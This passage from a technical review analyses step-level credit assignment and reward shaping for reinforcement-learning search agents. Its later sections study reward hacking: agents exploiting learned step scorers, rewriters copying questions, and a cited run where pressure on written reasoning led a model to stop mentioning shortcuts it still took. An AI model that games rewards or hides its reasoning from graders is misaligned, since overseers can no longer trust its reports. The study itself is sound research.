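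In a simulated online shop, for example, one agent opens the wrong item, returns to the results page, opens the right item and buys it. Another agent clicks through to the next page of results and never finds the item. With a final reward of 1 and $\gamma=0.95$, the wrong click is three actions before the reward and gets $0.95^3\approx0.86$. The right click gets 0.95, and the click to the next page gets 0. Subtracting the mean of these three values gives about 0.25, 0.35 and −0.60. GiGPO ranks the three choices sensibly, but the wrong click still gets positive credit because the agent recovered from it.

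Feng and colleagues tested GiGPO in this shop and in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. Over three training runs with a 7-billion-parameter model, the success rate was 90.8% in ALFWorld, compared with 77.6% for GRPO, and 75.2% in the shop, compared with 66.1%. More than 65% of the distinct states in ALFWorld recurred. Early in training, many repeats came from agents going in loops. Later, most states occurred six to eight times in groups of eight rollouts, probably because the agents had all learned the same route. If the agents also choose the same action, the comparison measures only what happened afterwards.

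Exact matches are much rarer in document search. A search agent's state includes the question and everything it has written and read, so two rollouts usually differ after their first reasoning passage. Rollouts for the same question always match at the first step, but comparing them there adds little to GRPO except a preference for shorter ones. If a later state has no match, its step advantage is zero and GiGPO falls back on GRPO for that step.

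Looser matching finds more pairs of states to compare. *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) describes GiGPO as needing a rule for deciding whether two states mean the same thing, and Zhao and colleagues describe GiGPO's matching as based on text similarity. But two histories can use nearly the same words even though only one contains a crucial fact. Comparing them would then credit the next query for evidence the agent already had.

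### SLATE: branching for one step only

*Truncated Step-Level Sampling with Process Rewards for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning* (Samarinas, Chang and Zamani, 2026) introduces SLATE, which compares candidates for a single step instead of running each continuation to the end. At each step, SLATE samples five candidates from the same beginning, each consisting of reasoning followed by a query or an answer. The judge model, Gemma3-27B, scores the reasoning and the query or answer separately as −1, 0 or 1. Each candidate's advantage is the sum of its two scores, standardised across the five candidates.

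SLATE then chooses one candidate at random, favouring higher advantages, runs the candidate's query if there is one, and repeats the process from the new state. If the scores are 2, 1, 1, 1 and 0, the advantages are about 1.58, 0, 0, 0 and −1.58. At a temperature of 0.7, which SLATE uses, SLATE continues from the best candidate 76% of the time.

The judge scores every query before seeing any results, and then only the chosen query runs. A well-written query therefore gets full credit even if the search engine returns nothing useful.

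Answers also earn a bonus for stopping early, worth 0.075 at the first of four steps. This bonus can have a large effect after standardisation. If four good queries and a correct answer would otherwise all score 2, the bonus gives the answer an advantage of 2 and each query an advantage of −0.5.

#### The variance argument

Samarinas and colleagues argue that SLATE's advantages are less noisy than those from complete rollouts. Let $r_t$ be the score at step $t$, $F_t$ the sum of all later scores and $R$ the total over $T$ steps. Before division by the standard deviation, an advantage from $G$ complete rollouts has variance $(1-1/G)\,\mathrm{Var}[R]$. An advantage from $k$ candidates with the shared beginning $\tau_{<t}$ has variance $(1-1/k)\,\mathrm{Var}[r_t\mid\tau_{<t}]$. The earlier scores are fixed once the beginning is fixed, so

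$$\mathrm{Var}[R\mid\tau_{<t}]=\mathrm{Var}[r_t\mid\tau_{<t}]+\mathrm{Var}[F_t\mid\tau_{<t}]+2\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_t,F_t\mid\tau_{<t}).$$

The first assumption is that the covariance is not negative. The score of one step then varies no more than the total, and with $k=G$ SLATE's variance is, on average, no higher than that of complete rollouts. If step scores are also independent given what came before, and every step varies equally, the bound falls to $1/T$ of the variance of complete rollouts. For example, with four steps that each have a variance of 0.5, and groups of five, the variance is $0.8\times2=1.6$ for complete rollouts and $0.8\times0.5=0.4$ for SLATE.

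The covariance could be negative in practice, because an excellent query may let the agent answer sooner, leaving fewer later steps to earn scores. More importantly, the two variances belong to different quantities. SLATE's advantage excludes everything that happens after the step, which is partly why it is less noisy. Samarinas and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and argue that the resulting bias is small when rollouts have at most four steps.

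Standardisation also limits how far the theorem applies to the actual algorithm. Both GRPO and SLATE divide by the group's standard deviation, which gives the advantages the same spread in any group whose rewards are not all equal. SLATE's benefit is instead that all the differences within a group come from the step it is training.

#### Results

SLATE averaged 0.461 exact match over the seven question sets with the 7-billion-parameter base model, compared with 0.431 for Search-R1. With the 3-billion-parameter model, SLATE averaged 0.396 and Search-R1 averaged 0.303. The larger gain with the smaller model mostly reflects a weak baseline, since Search-R1 with a format reward reached 0.389.

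The table separates the effects of the judge and the branching for the larger model, using average exact match on the four multi-hop sets.

| Training | Average |
|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 0.361 |
| SLATE with exact match only | 0.368 |
| Judge scores with complete rollouts | 0.390 |
| Full SLATE | 0.401 |

The judge therefore accounts for most of the improvement, and branching adds 1.1 points. Increasing the number of candidates from five to seven brought no further gain.

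### IGRPO: choosing which branches to extend

Random branching can waste computation on rollouts that have already gone wrong. *TreeHCA* describes methods, such as AT²PO and AEPO, that use the model's uncertainty to decide where to branch. *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (IGRPO; Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the probability of the correct answer instead.

Let $s(h)$ be the average probability per token (a geometric mean) that the model gives the reference answer after the partial rollout $h$, and let $\mathrm{IG}(h)$ be the change in $s$ from the latest search. IGRPO chooses which partial rollouts to extend with probability

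$$p(h)\propto\exp\Big(\gamma\,\frac{s(h)+\mathrm{IG}(h)}{2}\Big).$$

Here $\gamma$ controls how strongly IGRPO favors promising branches. Suppose one search raises the answer's probability from 0.3 to 0.6 and another lowers it from 0.3 to 0.2, giving them values of 0.45 and 0.05. With $\gamma=1$, the setting in the main experiments, IGRPO picks the first search 60% of the time, so the preference is mild. With $\gamma=5$, it would pick that search 88% of the time.

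Completed rollouts get an ordinary GRPO advantage, with no separate credit for each step. IGRPO also trains on branches that it stopped extending, and rewards them with half of $s(h)$ early in training and all of it later. With a 3-billion-parameter model, setting those rewards to zero lowered average exact match from 39.9% to 36.9%, so the method's performance depends on using information gain as a reward as well as a guide.

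That 39.9% compares with 37.0% for GiGPO, 36.3% for IGPO and 35.9% for Tree-GRPO. With 7 billion parameters, IGRPO scored 44.6%, and the other three scored 42.8%, 41.7% and 40.8% respectively. Choosing branches at random within IGRPO lowered the smaller model's score to 35.5%, and combining random trees with IGPO's step credit gave 35.8%. Favouring promising branches therefore seems to help, but it also means that the training rollouts no longer represent the agent's usual behaviour. Zhang and colleagues prove what distribution the rollouts would approach with an unlimited budget, but their experiments allowed only five extensions per stage.

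### What the comparisons cost

The table shows how much computation each method needs for one question when every rollout makes three searches and then answers. A turn is a search step or an answer. To make the methods comparable, the table assumes eight samples for each, except in the fourth row.

| Approach | Searches | Turns generated | Extra scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO or GiGPO, separate rollouts | 24 | 32 | None for GRPO, state matching for GiGPO |
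| The example tree, two first queries with four continuations each | 18 | 26 | None |
| IGRPO, eight extensions per stage | 24 | 32 | About 24 answer probabilities |
| One rollout, with four continuations from the start and after each search | 27 | 44 | None |
| SLATE, eight candidates per step | 3 | 32 | 64 judge scores |

The fourth row resembles VinePPO, an earlier method. *Why Tree-Style Branching Matters for Thought Advantage Estimation in GRPO* (2025) explains that VinePPO estimates values by running several continuations. The fourth row gives a separate estimate for every search, but only for one rollout, and each estimate is as noisy as those in the example.

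SLATE saves the most where a search engine charges for each query. But it generates as much text as GRPO and needs a large judge model. Samarinas and colleagues calculate that SLATE could match GRPO's variance with only $1/T$ as many generated tokens if all three assumptions hold and it uses fewer candidates. Their main experiments used five candidates per step, the same as the number of rollouts in each of Search-R1's GRPO groups.

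GiGPO's matching took 0.54 seconds of each roughly 363-second training iteration in ALFWorld. That is 0.15%, rather than the 0.002% stated in the paper, but still negligible. IGRPO took 443.3 seconds per training step, 20% more than IGPO's 368.9. Zhang and colleagues gave IGPO a similar increase in computation by using six rollouts per question instead of five. This raised its average on the multi-hop sets from 28.1% to 30.4%, compared with 31.3% for IGRPO. Most of IGRPO's lead over IGPO on those questions disappears when their budgets are similar.

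## When step rewards change which behaviour is optimal

Step rewards change the total reward that the agent is trained to maximise. If the policy with the highest new total is not the one that answers the most questions correctly, even perfect training will produce the wrong behaviour. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal and added a bonus that seemed sensible, but the agent learned to ride in loops, collecting the bonus each time. A year later, Ng, Harada and Russell described a form of extra reward that does not change which policy is optimal.

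### Potential-based shaping

The extra reward comes from a potential $\Phi$, a function that gives every state a number, such as a rough estimate of how promising the state is. For a search agent, the state is the question and all the text so far. A move from state $s$ to state $s'$ earns

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount that the task applies to its own rewards. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that adding $F$ leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. The proof adds up the extra rewards over $T$ moves:

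$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The starting potential $\Phi(s_0)$ is fixed before the agent acts. In a task that never ends, the term with the last potential shrinks to zero if $\gamma$ is below 1 and $\Phi$ is bounded. Every policy's expected return then falls by the same $\Phi(s_0)$, so the best policy doesn't change.

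The discount factor in the shaping formula has to match the one used to compute the agent's return. Suppose $\gamma=0.9$ and an agent moves from a state with potential 0 to one with potential 1 and back. The formula gives 0.9 for the first move and −1 for the second, which becomes −0.9 after discounting, so the rewards for the loop add up to zero. Plain differences in potential would give 1 and then −0.9 after discounting, a net gain of 0.1 for the loop. Most of the search agents described here use $\gamma=1$, where the two versions are the same.

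*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) states the converse of this theorem. Among extra rewards that depend only on single moves, only those with the potential form leave the optimal behaviour unchanged whatever the task's rewards and dynamics, apart from rescalings of the original reward. Other bonuses may be harmless in a particular task, but this has to be shown for that task.

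### The condition for tasks that end

A search rollout ends, so the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ remains, and it depends on what the agent did. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. The first gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, while the second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. If the agent chooses between them from a state with potential 0 and $\gamma=0.9$, the shaped return is $0.9\times1000=900$ for the first and $100+0.9\times10=109$ for the second. The agent therefore chooses the first and misses the reward of 100.

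Grześ had earlier proposed giving no extra reward on the last move. That doesn't solve the problem, because the states just before the end can also differ in potential. The solution is to set the potential to zero wherever a rollout stops, even if it stops because the agent has run out of searches. With $\gamma=1$, the extra reward on the last move is then $-\Phi(s_{T-1})$, which cancels the rollout's earlier step rewards and subtracts the constant $\Phi(s_0)$.

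*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) notes that the guarantee also covers potentials that depend on the whole history, provided the discounts match and the final potential is zero. With $\gamma=1$, any step reward that a program can compute from the rollout so far is the change in a running total, and that total is a potential of this kind. Almost any step reward for a search agent therefore has the right form until the rollout ends. Whether the guarantee holds then depends on whether the agent keeps the total or has it subtracted at the end, which brings the final potential to zero.

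### Evidence coverage as a lasting bonus

Step rewards for evidence coverage change which behaviour is optimal, because the gains add up to the final coverage and are never subtracted later. Suppose an agent has found two of the three facts it needs and has an 80% chance of answering correctly if it answers now. One more search would find the third fact but also return distracting text, which lowers that chance to 75%. The weight on coverage is 0.25, as in the experiments of Huang and colleagues, and the other numbers are invented.

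| | Answer now | Search once more, then answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a correct answer | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Coverage reward still to come | 0 | $0.25\times\tfrac13=0.083$ |
| Total if the agent keeps the bonus | 0.80 | 0.833 |
| Amount taken back at the end | 0.167 | 0.25 |
| Total if the bonus is taken back | 0.633 | 0.583 |

An agent that keeps the bonus should search, even though searching makes it less accurate. If the bonus is taken back, answering now is again better by 0.05. At this weight, finding a third of the evidence outweighs any loss of accuracy up to 8.3 percentage points. In the Rosenstone question described earlier, the unnecessary second search would receive a bonus of 0.125.

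A designer may want this trade-off. If users need answers backed by evidence, a correct answer with full support is better than a lucky guess, and GTA-RAG is designed to give it twice the reward. But the agent is then learning a different task, and accuracy alone no longer measures how well it has learned. The gain in StepSearch is a lasting bonus of the same kind, and its redundancy penalty is a lasting deduction.

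Taking the bonus back also restores ties between failed rollouts. The four failed rollouts from earlier had coverage of 2/3, 1/3, 0 and 0. At a weight of 0.25, their step rewards add up to 0.167, 0.083, 0 and 0, which breaks the tie. Once these sums are subtracted at the last move, all four totals are zero and GRPO has no differences to learn from. In general, the shaping rewards in a rollout add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$, which is the same for every rollout of a question, so subtracting the group mean removes them completely. If GRPO gives each rollout one total, step rewards cannot both break ties and satisfy the theorem.

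*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) makes the same point about tasks that give a reward only for reaching a goal. If the final potential is zero, all attempts that miss the goal have equal returns, as they did without shaping. The paper's method keeps nonzero final potentials, which have a stronger effect on learning speed but remove the guarantee that the optimal behaviour stays the same.

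Some lasting bonuses are harmless because they measure the objective itself. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) trains one model to search and another to write the answer. After each search, the second model writes an answer from the evidence so far, and the step reward is the change in the score that the searcher would get if it stopped there. These rewards add up to the final score minus the score with no evidence. The searcher cannot affect the score with no evidence, so the sum ranks searchers exactly as the final score does.

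### How subtracting the mean affects the number of searches

Information-gain rewards add up to the rise in the answer's log-probability from the start of the rollout to the last search, so they are also a lasting bonus. IGPO departs from the theorem in a second way because it standardises the gains, which creates the penalty or bonus for longer searching described earlier. This effect follows from Wang and colleagues' formula, but they do not report it.

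IGPO subtracts the group's mean gain $\mu$ once per search, and the agent decides how many searches to make, so the subtraction can change which behaviour is optimal. Subtracting $\mu$ once per rollout would avoid this, because every rollout would lose the same amount. With $\gamma=1$, an extra search with gain $g$ adds $(g-\mu)/\sigma$ to the total, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the group's gains, so it raises the total only if $g$ is above the mean. The table shows $(g-\mu)/\sigma$ for $\sigma=0.5$, treating $\mu$ as fixed.

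| Mean gain in the group | Search that gains 0.1 | Search that changes nothing | Search that loses 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.2 | −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.6 |
| −0.2 | +0.6 | +0.4 | +0.2 |

With a positive mean, even a slightly helpful search loses credit, which discourages padding but may also make the agent stop early. Even a mildly harmful search earns credit when the mean is negative. This is most likely when the model already knows the answer or the search engine keeps returning misleading pages, which is often when the agent should stop. The effect weakens as agents pad their rollouts, because searches with zero gain pull the mean towards zero.

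Chen, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *A²TGPO*, object to a related feature of IGPO. The advantage of an early search includes the standardised gains of every search after it, so it tends to be larger than that of a late search. If the gains are independent, the variance of their sum grows in proportion to the number of terms. A²TGPO therefore divides the sum by the square root of that number. It also compares each gain only with gains at the same position in other rollouts.

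A²TGPO divides the sum of the standardised gains by the square root of the number of gains in it, which keeps the advantages on a similar scale. They still depend on the number of searches, partly because the program subtracts a mean at every position the rollout reaches. The division also has an effect of its own. If the standardised gains total 2, the first search gets a credit of 2 when there was one search, but only 1 when there were four. A²TGPO scored about 1.7 points higher than existing methods on average, but it also changed the clipping range, so this improvement doesn't show how much the rescaling helped.

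### TIPS

Xie, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *TIPS*, built an information-gain reward around the shaping theorem. A frozen copy of the agent, called the teacher, reads the text so far, $S$, and scores the log-probability of giving any of the $M$ accepted answers:

$$\Phi(S)=\log\sum_{m=1}^{M}p_{\text{teach}}\big(A^{(m)}\mid S\big),\qquad \Delta_k=\alpha\,\big[\Phi(S_k)-\Phi(S_{k-1})\big].$$

TIPS gives step $k$ a reward of $\Delta_k$, scaled by $\alpha$, on the step's last token. It trains with PPO and sets both $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ to 1. It does not subtract a group mean from each gain, so it has no built-in penalty per search. A newer copy of the agent replaces the teacher about every 200 updates.

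Xie and colleagues state that this reward preserves the optimal policy, but their proof does not apply to the reward their pseudocode computes. The proof assumes that the potential of the finished rollout, $\Phi(S_K)$, is zero, and they claim that one can always arrange this by subtracting a constant from $\Phi$. This is wrong because rollouts end with different potentials, so no single constant makes all of them zero. Subtracting a constant also leaves the differences in $\Phi$ unchanged. The program would have to set the final potential to zero in each rollout, but the pseudocode takes plain differences throughout, so the agent keeps $\alpha[\Phi(S_K)-\Phi(S_0)]$.

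Xie and colleagues recommend choosing $\alpha$ so that a typical step reward is about 0.2, while a correct answer earns 1. A typical step reward therefore adds about as much reward as a 20-percentage-point increase in accuracy. This step reward does less damage than a coverage bonus of the same size would, because evidence that makes the correct answer more probable usually also makes the agent more accurate.

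The two can still conflict, because a logarithm penalises very low probabilities heavily. Suppose one search always leaves the agent with a 50% chance of being right, while another leaves it with a 95% chance half the time and a 10% chance the other half. The second is more accurate on average, at 52.5%. If the teacher's probabilities equal these chances and $\alpha=0.2$, the first search is worth $0.5+0.2\ln0.5\approx0.36$ and the second only about 0.29, ignoring the starting potential, which is the same for both. The agent should therefore choose the safer, less accurate search.

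With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, TIPS raised average exact match over the seven question sets from PPO's 37.3% to 41.7%, and average F1 from 45.1 to 51.2. The gains of 11.8% and 13.6% in the abstract are relative to PPO; the absolute gains are 4.4 and 6.2 points. Nearly all of the improvement in exact match came from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, which each rose by 8 to 10 points. With the 3-billion-parameter model, exact match rose from 30.2% to 33.6%, which only equals GRPO without step rewards in the Search-R1 follow-up.

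The theorem does not explain these gains. If the final potential were zero, shaping would shift the return of every token in step $k$ by $-\alpha\Phi(S_{k-1})$. This shift depends only on the text before the step, so an accurate value model would predict it, and it would cancel out of the advantages. Xie and colleagues also write that shaping does not affect learning based on advantages. The improvement must therefore come from the lasting bonus, from changes in the value model's errors, or from both, and the experiments do not separate them.

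Other results also show that the theorem gives little protection in practice. It holds for any potential, however poor, yet changing the teacher that scores the steps to Llama-3.1-8B cut the 7-billion-parameter agent's exact match to 29.0%, well below PPO. A Qwen3-4B model already trained with TIPS was hardly better as a teacher, at 30.0%. Xie and colleagues conclude that it matters more for the teacher to behave like the agent than to be strong. Raising the average step reward to between 0.3 and 1 also hurt performance, cutting the 7-billion-parameter model's relative gain over PPO from 11.9% to 3.1% and leaving Qwen3-4B 3.4% worse than PPO.

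In another variant, a step earned a reward only if it raised the potential above its previous maximum, the same rule that evidence coverage uses. Xie and colleagues argue that this also preserves the optimal policy, because the total depends only on the earlier maximum and the final one. But the agent's searches determine the final maximum, so this is another lasting bonus. The variant scored 35.2% on exact match, compared with 40.9% for ordinary information gain in the same tests. A simpler reward, which gave a small fixed amount for every search that ran without an error, scored 29.5%. It rewards the agent for searching even when it doesn't need to, although the low score alone doesn't prove that the agent searched too much.

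A potential can be computed without the correct answer. *Self-Induced Outcome Potential* (2026) groups the final answers of several rollouts by meaning, estimates how reliable each group is, and rewards steps that increase support for the reliable ones. On seven question sets, this performed almost as well as training with known answers. But if the agent keeps the final support as a bonus, it can also earn credit for moving towards a popular wrong answer.

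### Learning speed and practical training

Preserving the best policy doesn't make it easier to find. Bahrpeyma cites a 2003 result showing that shaping in Q-learning with a table of values has the same effect on updates as starting the table at $\Phi$ instead of zero. How quickly the learner improves therefore depends on how good the potential is. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that the benefit also depends on the initial value estimates and the task's own rewards, and that even shifting the potential by a constant can change it. Language models do not learn from such a table, so these results apply only loosely to PPO.

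The theorem also concerns exact expected returns, whereas PPO and GRPO make a limited number of noisy updates. Clipping treats positive and negative advantages differently, so if shaping changes the value model's errors, it can change which updates are blocked. Dividing by a group's standard deviation can turn a tiny bonus into a full-size update, as happened in tied groups. In TIPS, replacing the teacher changes the potential during training. The terms still cancel within each rollout because it uses a single teacher, but the value model has to adjust to the new scores. Bahrpeyma warns more generally against claiming that the original task's optimum is preserved when the potential depends on the learner's own parameters.

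TIPS trained its agent for at most 500 steps, which may not be enough to bring it close to the optimum of either reward. A short run can therefore end with poor behaviour even if the reward is safe in theory, and a lasting bonus may do little harm if training stops before the agent learns to exploit it.

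## How agents exploit step rewards and what limits it

Step rewards can change how an agent searches within a training run of ordinary length. Some changes are side effects, such as extra searches that find nothing new. Others are reward hacking, in which the agent raises its score without doing the task any better.

### Search habits under four training methods

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with Search-R1, GiGPO, IGPO and Tree-GRPO in the same code. Only Search-R1 gave no separate credit to individual steps. They then ran the agents on 2,000 held-out questions with annotated supporting documents.

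For each search by the trained agent, the untrained Qwen3-8B was given the history up to that point and wrote its own query. This comparison tested whether training had improved the queries. In the table, recall is the share of the supporting documents that a search returned. Repeats are the share of returned documents that an earlier search had already found.

| Method | Searches per question | Recall, trained | Recall, untrained | Repeats, trained | Repeats, untrained |
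|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 2.00 | 37.2% | 41.7% | 4.2% | 7.9% |
| GiGPO | 1.67 | 49.6% | 40.0% | 10.5% | 7.6% |
| IGPO | 3.00 | 43.1% | 43.6% | 40.2% | 36.0% |
| Tree-GRPO | 2.05 | 39.8% | 42.6% | 26.5% | 8.7% |

Only GiGPO made the agent better at writing queries that find supporting documents. Search-R1 lowered recall but trained the agent to look for documents it had not yet seen.

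The untrained model repeated 36% of documents when it continued the same histories, close to IGPO's 40%. Most of IGPO's repetition therefore seems to come from continuing to search when little is left to find, rather than from a reward for repetition, although the untrained model may also have imitated the repeated queries in those histories. Tree-GRPO's repetition is more clearly due to its queries, which repeated three times as many documents as the untrained model's did. IGPO's extra searches mainly used more computation and did not make it less accurate on these questions, where it scored highest of the four.

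Zhao and colleagues trace these habits to how each method assigns credit. GiGPO discounts the final reward by the number of actions between it and a step, which favours short rollouts. IGPO rewards each step for its information gain. When the answer is wrong, those gains dominate the update, which, they argue, pushes the agent to keep searching. Tree-GRPO only compares branches, so it doesn't strongly favour short or long rollouts.

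Their own search counts support the explanation for GiGPO better than the one for IGPO. GiGPO agents averaged between 1.58 and 1.67 searches across five combinations of model and tool-call format. IGPO agents averaged 2.99 and 2.72 with the Hermes format, which the models already knew from earlier training. With Search-R1's tags, the same two models averaged 1.92 and 2.01, slightly fewer than agents trained with Search-R1 itself. Also with those tags, a base model searched exactly once per question. A reward that encouraged searching in general should have had the same effect in both formats. IGPO also subtracts the group's mean gain from each step, so an extra search doesn't automatically earn credit.

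Long searches can also arise without a step reward. When Zhao and colleagues allowed up to 32 searches, Search-R1 and IGPO agents averaged about eight searches each, while GiGPO and Tree-GRPO agents averaged about four.

### Learned scorers

An agent can also exploit the mistakes of a learned scorer. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) measured this with a method called AgentPRM in ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores. The scorer learned from 10,000 rollouts to predict, after each action, how well an attempt would turn out. A 3-billion-parameter agent then trained to maximise these predictions, with a penalty for moving too far from its previous version. This stage did not use the actual success of a task.

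The agent's success rate began to fall after 400 training steps, dropping from 82% to 70%, while its average step score on validation tasks kept rising. This divergence is evidence of reward hacking. A falling success rate alone would prove little, since Zhao and colleagues found that accuracy usually peaked in the first half of training even with Search-R1.

Choudhury trained several scorers on different parts of the data to try to detect the problem without measuring success. Differences in their scores for the agent's new behaviour could have served as a warning, but all the scores rose together, perhaps because the scorers were trained on the same kind of rollouts and made the same errors. Researchers training agents on short-answer questions have an easier check, because a program can compare the agent's answers on held-out questions with the reference answers.

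Retraining the scorer worked better. Choudhury collected new rollouts from the improved agent, trained a new scorer on them and repeated the process. The agent's success rate rose from 64.9% before reinforcement learning to 73.9%, 85.8% and 88.1% after successive rounds. In each round, the success rate began to level off as the agent moved beyond the behaviour its scorer had learned from, and a new scorer allowed further progress. TIPS regularly replaces its teacher as a similar precaution.

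In the later PRO-Step experiments on search agents, existing step scorers showed a related weakness even without training, choosing worse answers as the number of rollouts grew. Reinforcement learning searches for overrated rollouts much more persistently, so a scorer that picks well from a few rollouts may still be a poor training target.

The Chinese company DeepSeek had already decided against step scorers when it trained its reasoning model. In *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025), it gave three reasons:

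- It is hard to define a step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to determine whether an intermediate step is correct, because automatic labels may be unreliable and human labelling doesn't scale.
- A learned scorer leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes more computation and complicates the training process.

The first problem applies less to search agents, because each query and its results form a natural step. Gold documents and reference answers partly solve the second problem for questions that have them. The third problem still applies to any learned scorer. In AgentPRM, for example, retraining helped but required 10,000 new rollouts per round.

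### Query rewriters that copied the question

Replacing a learned scorer with a fixed formula doesn't prevent exploitation, as StepSearch showed when its training collapsed with only the keyword reward. Even rewarding retrieval quality directly can teach models unhelpful behavior. *SAGE* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied models that rewrite a question once before a single search. The reward was NDCG@10, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when relevant documents appear nearer the top of the first ten results. When *SAGE* reproduced two earlier methods, the models learned to copy the question unchanged.

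Copying the original question was safer than rewriting it. On HotpotQA, the original questions scored 0.663 and rewrites by an untrained Qwen3-4B scored 0.637, so a model that tried rewriting would at first lose reward on average. Many search models have also trained on these question sets, and even a sensible change of wording can make them perform worse. One earlier method further encouraged copying by telling the model to keep the question if it could not improve it.

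The table shows the effect of two remedies on HotpotQA.

| Training | NDCG@10 | Questions copied unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt that allows copying | 0.671 | 49.1% |
| Prompt that encourages rewriting | 0.694 | 4.9% |
| The same prompt, plus a penalty for copying | 0.692 | 0.2% |

The new prompt nearly eliminated copying and improved retrieval. The penalty removed most of the remaining copies but brought no further improvement, probably because the original wording was already best for some questions. It also applies only to identical text, so changing one word is enough to avoid it. (The paper's text gives the size of the penalty as 0.05, and its results table gives 0.02.)

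Copying the question is hardly reward hacking, because the copy earns its reward by finding relevant documents. But the model stops looking for a better query, and an agent that searches several times could develop the same habit. *GRASP* (Gandhi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that one semantic search with no further steps retrieved 73% of the gold paragraphs on HotpotQA and 47% on MuSiQue, so copying the question would already earn a high reward for evidence coverage. If the reward counted only new evidence, however, a second copy would earn nothing.

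### Scoring written reasoning

Some step rewards depend on what the agent writes between searches. HiPRAG checks whether statements made from memory are true, and CW-GRPO and PRO-Step check whether the retrieved documents support the reasoning. An agent can improve such a score by reasoning better, but also by leaving out statements a judge would object to.

The best measurement of this risk comes from general model training, not from search. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes it from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During a run in which training put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning, terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

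The model thus wrote 61% less about shortcuts, but this doesn't show that it took fewer. If the number of shortcuts really rose by 26%, unmentioned ones became about four times as common ($1.26\times36.4/11.2\approx4.1$), while openly discussed ones fell by only about a tenth.

In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at a roughly constant rate. This is good evidence that pressure on the reasoning made the model stop mentioning them in the other run, and that hiding the reasoning from the grader prevents this. However, the run was small and was not part of training any production model.

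The equivalent safeguard for search agents is to score only queries and retrieved documents, as evidence coverage does. HiPRAG looks easier to exploit because it deliberately passes steps that are correct but incomplete, so an agent that relies on a doubtful memory could avoid the penalty by not stating it. However, a judge that scores only queries and documents can't catch false statements in the agent's reasoning.

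### Discouraging repeats

Researchers have tried to prevent padding by penalising repeated searches or withholding credit from them. Penalties have had mixed results. StepSearch's redundancy penalty clearly helped only the larger agent, and HiPRAG's penalty for unnecessary searches worked only when combined with its penalty for missing searches. Wu and colleagues report that, with a 3-billion-parameter model trained using PPO, HiPRAG was more accurate than Search-R1 and averaged fewer searches per question (1.75 versus 2.45).

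Rewarding only new evidence is gentler than penalizing useless searches, because a useless search gets zero reward instead of a negative one. It also limits the gain from extra searches. If each step's reward is the rise in evidence coverage above its previous maximum, the step rewards in a rollout can't add up to more than full coverage, however many searches the agent makes.

The cap is less effective with a noisy score, such as the probability of the correct answer. Suppose several searches leave the agent's knowledge unchanged, but each produces a slightly different score by chance. With normally distributed noise, the highest of two scores is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the true value, and the highest of four is 1.03 above it. An agent that earns credit for each new maximum can therefore increase its reward just by searching again. This may partly explain why TIPS did worse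 when it rewarded only new maxima.

GRASP uses a different rule to limit padding. Its agent has semantic and keyword search tools that return single sentences, and a third tool for reading the whole paragraph around a sentence. The reading reward is the F1 between the paragraphs the agent has read and the gold paragraphs, so reading irrelevant paragraphs lowers it. On a question with two gold paragraphs, reading one of them scores 0.67 and reading both scores 1. Reading both plus an irrelevant one scores 0.8, whereas evidence coverage would still give full marks.

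### Keeping the bonus small

Giving a step reward a small weight limits how much an agent can gain by exploiting it. Several methods described earlier, including BiCAA and TIPS, became less accurate with larger step rewards. HiPRAG shows that the weight can also be too small. The table gives results for the 3-billion-parameter instruct model trained with PPO.

| Bonus weight $\lambda_p$ | Accuracy | Over-search rate | Under-search rate |
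|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.3% | 6.1% | 47.5% |
| 0.2 | 59.6% | 5.5% | 44.5% |
| 0.4 | 64.1% | 4.9% | 38.1% |
| 0.6 | 62.5% | 5.2% | 39.0% |

Wu and colleagues attribute the drop at 0.6 to the agent prioritizing clean steps over correct answers and becoming less likely to add steps that could fix a mistake. If so, its steps should have become cleaner, but both error rates were slightly higher than at 0.4. The drop could equally be chance variation between training runs.

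With GRPO, giving the step bonus a small weight also doesn't prevent exploitation when every answer in a group gets the same outcome reward. The bonus is then the only source of differences in reward, and dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels out the small weight. If all the answers are wrong, the update can reinforce the ones with the highest bonus.

### Paying the bonus only after a correct answer

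Gating gives a step bonus only if the final answer is right, so an agent can't earn the bonus with a wrong answer. HiPRAG gates its whole bonus this way and also requires the correct format.

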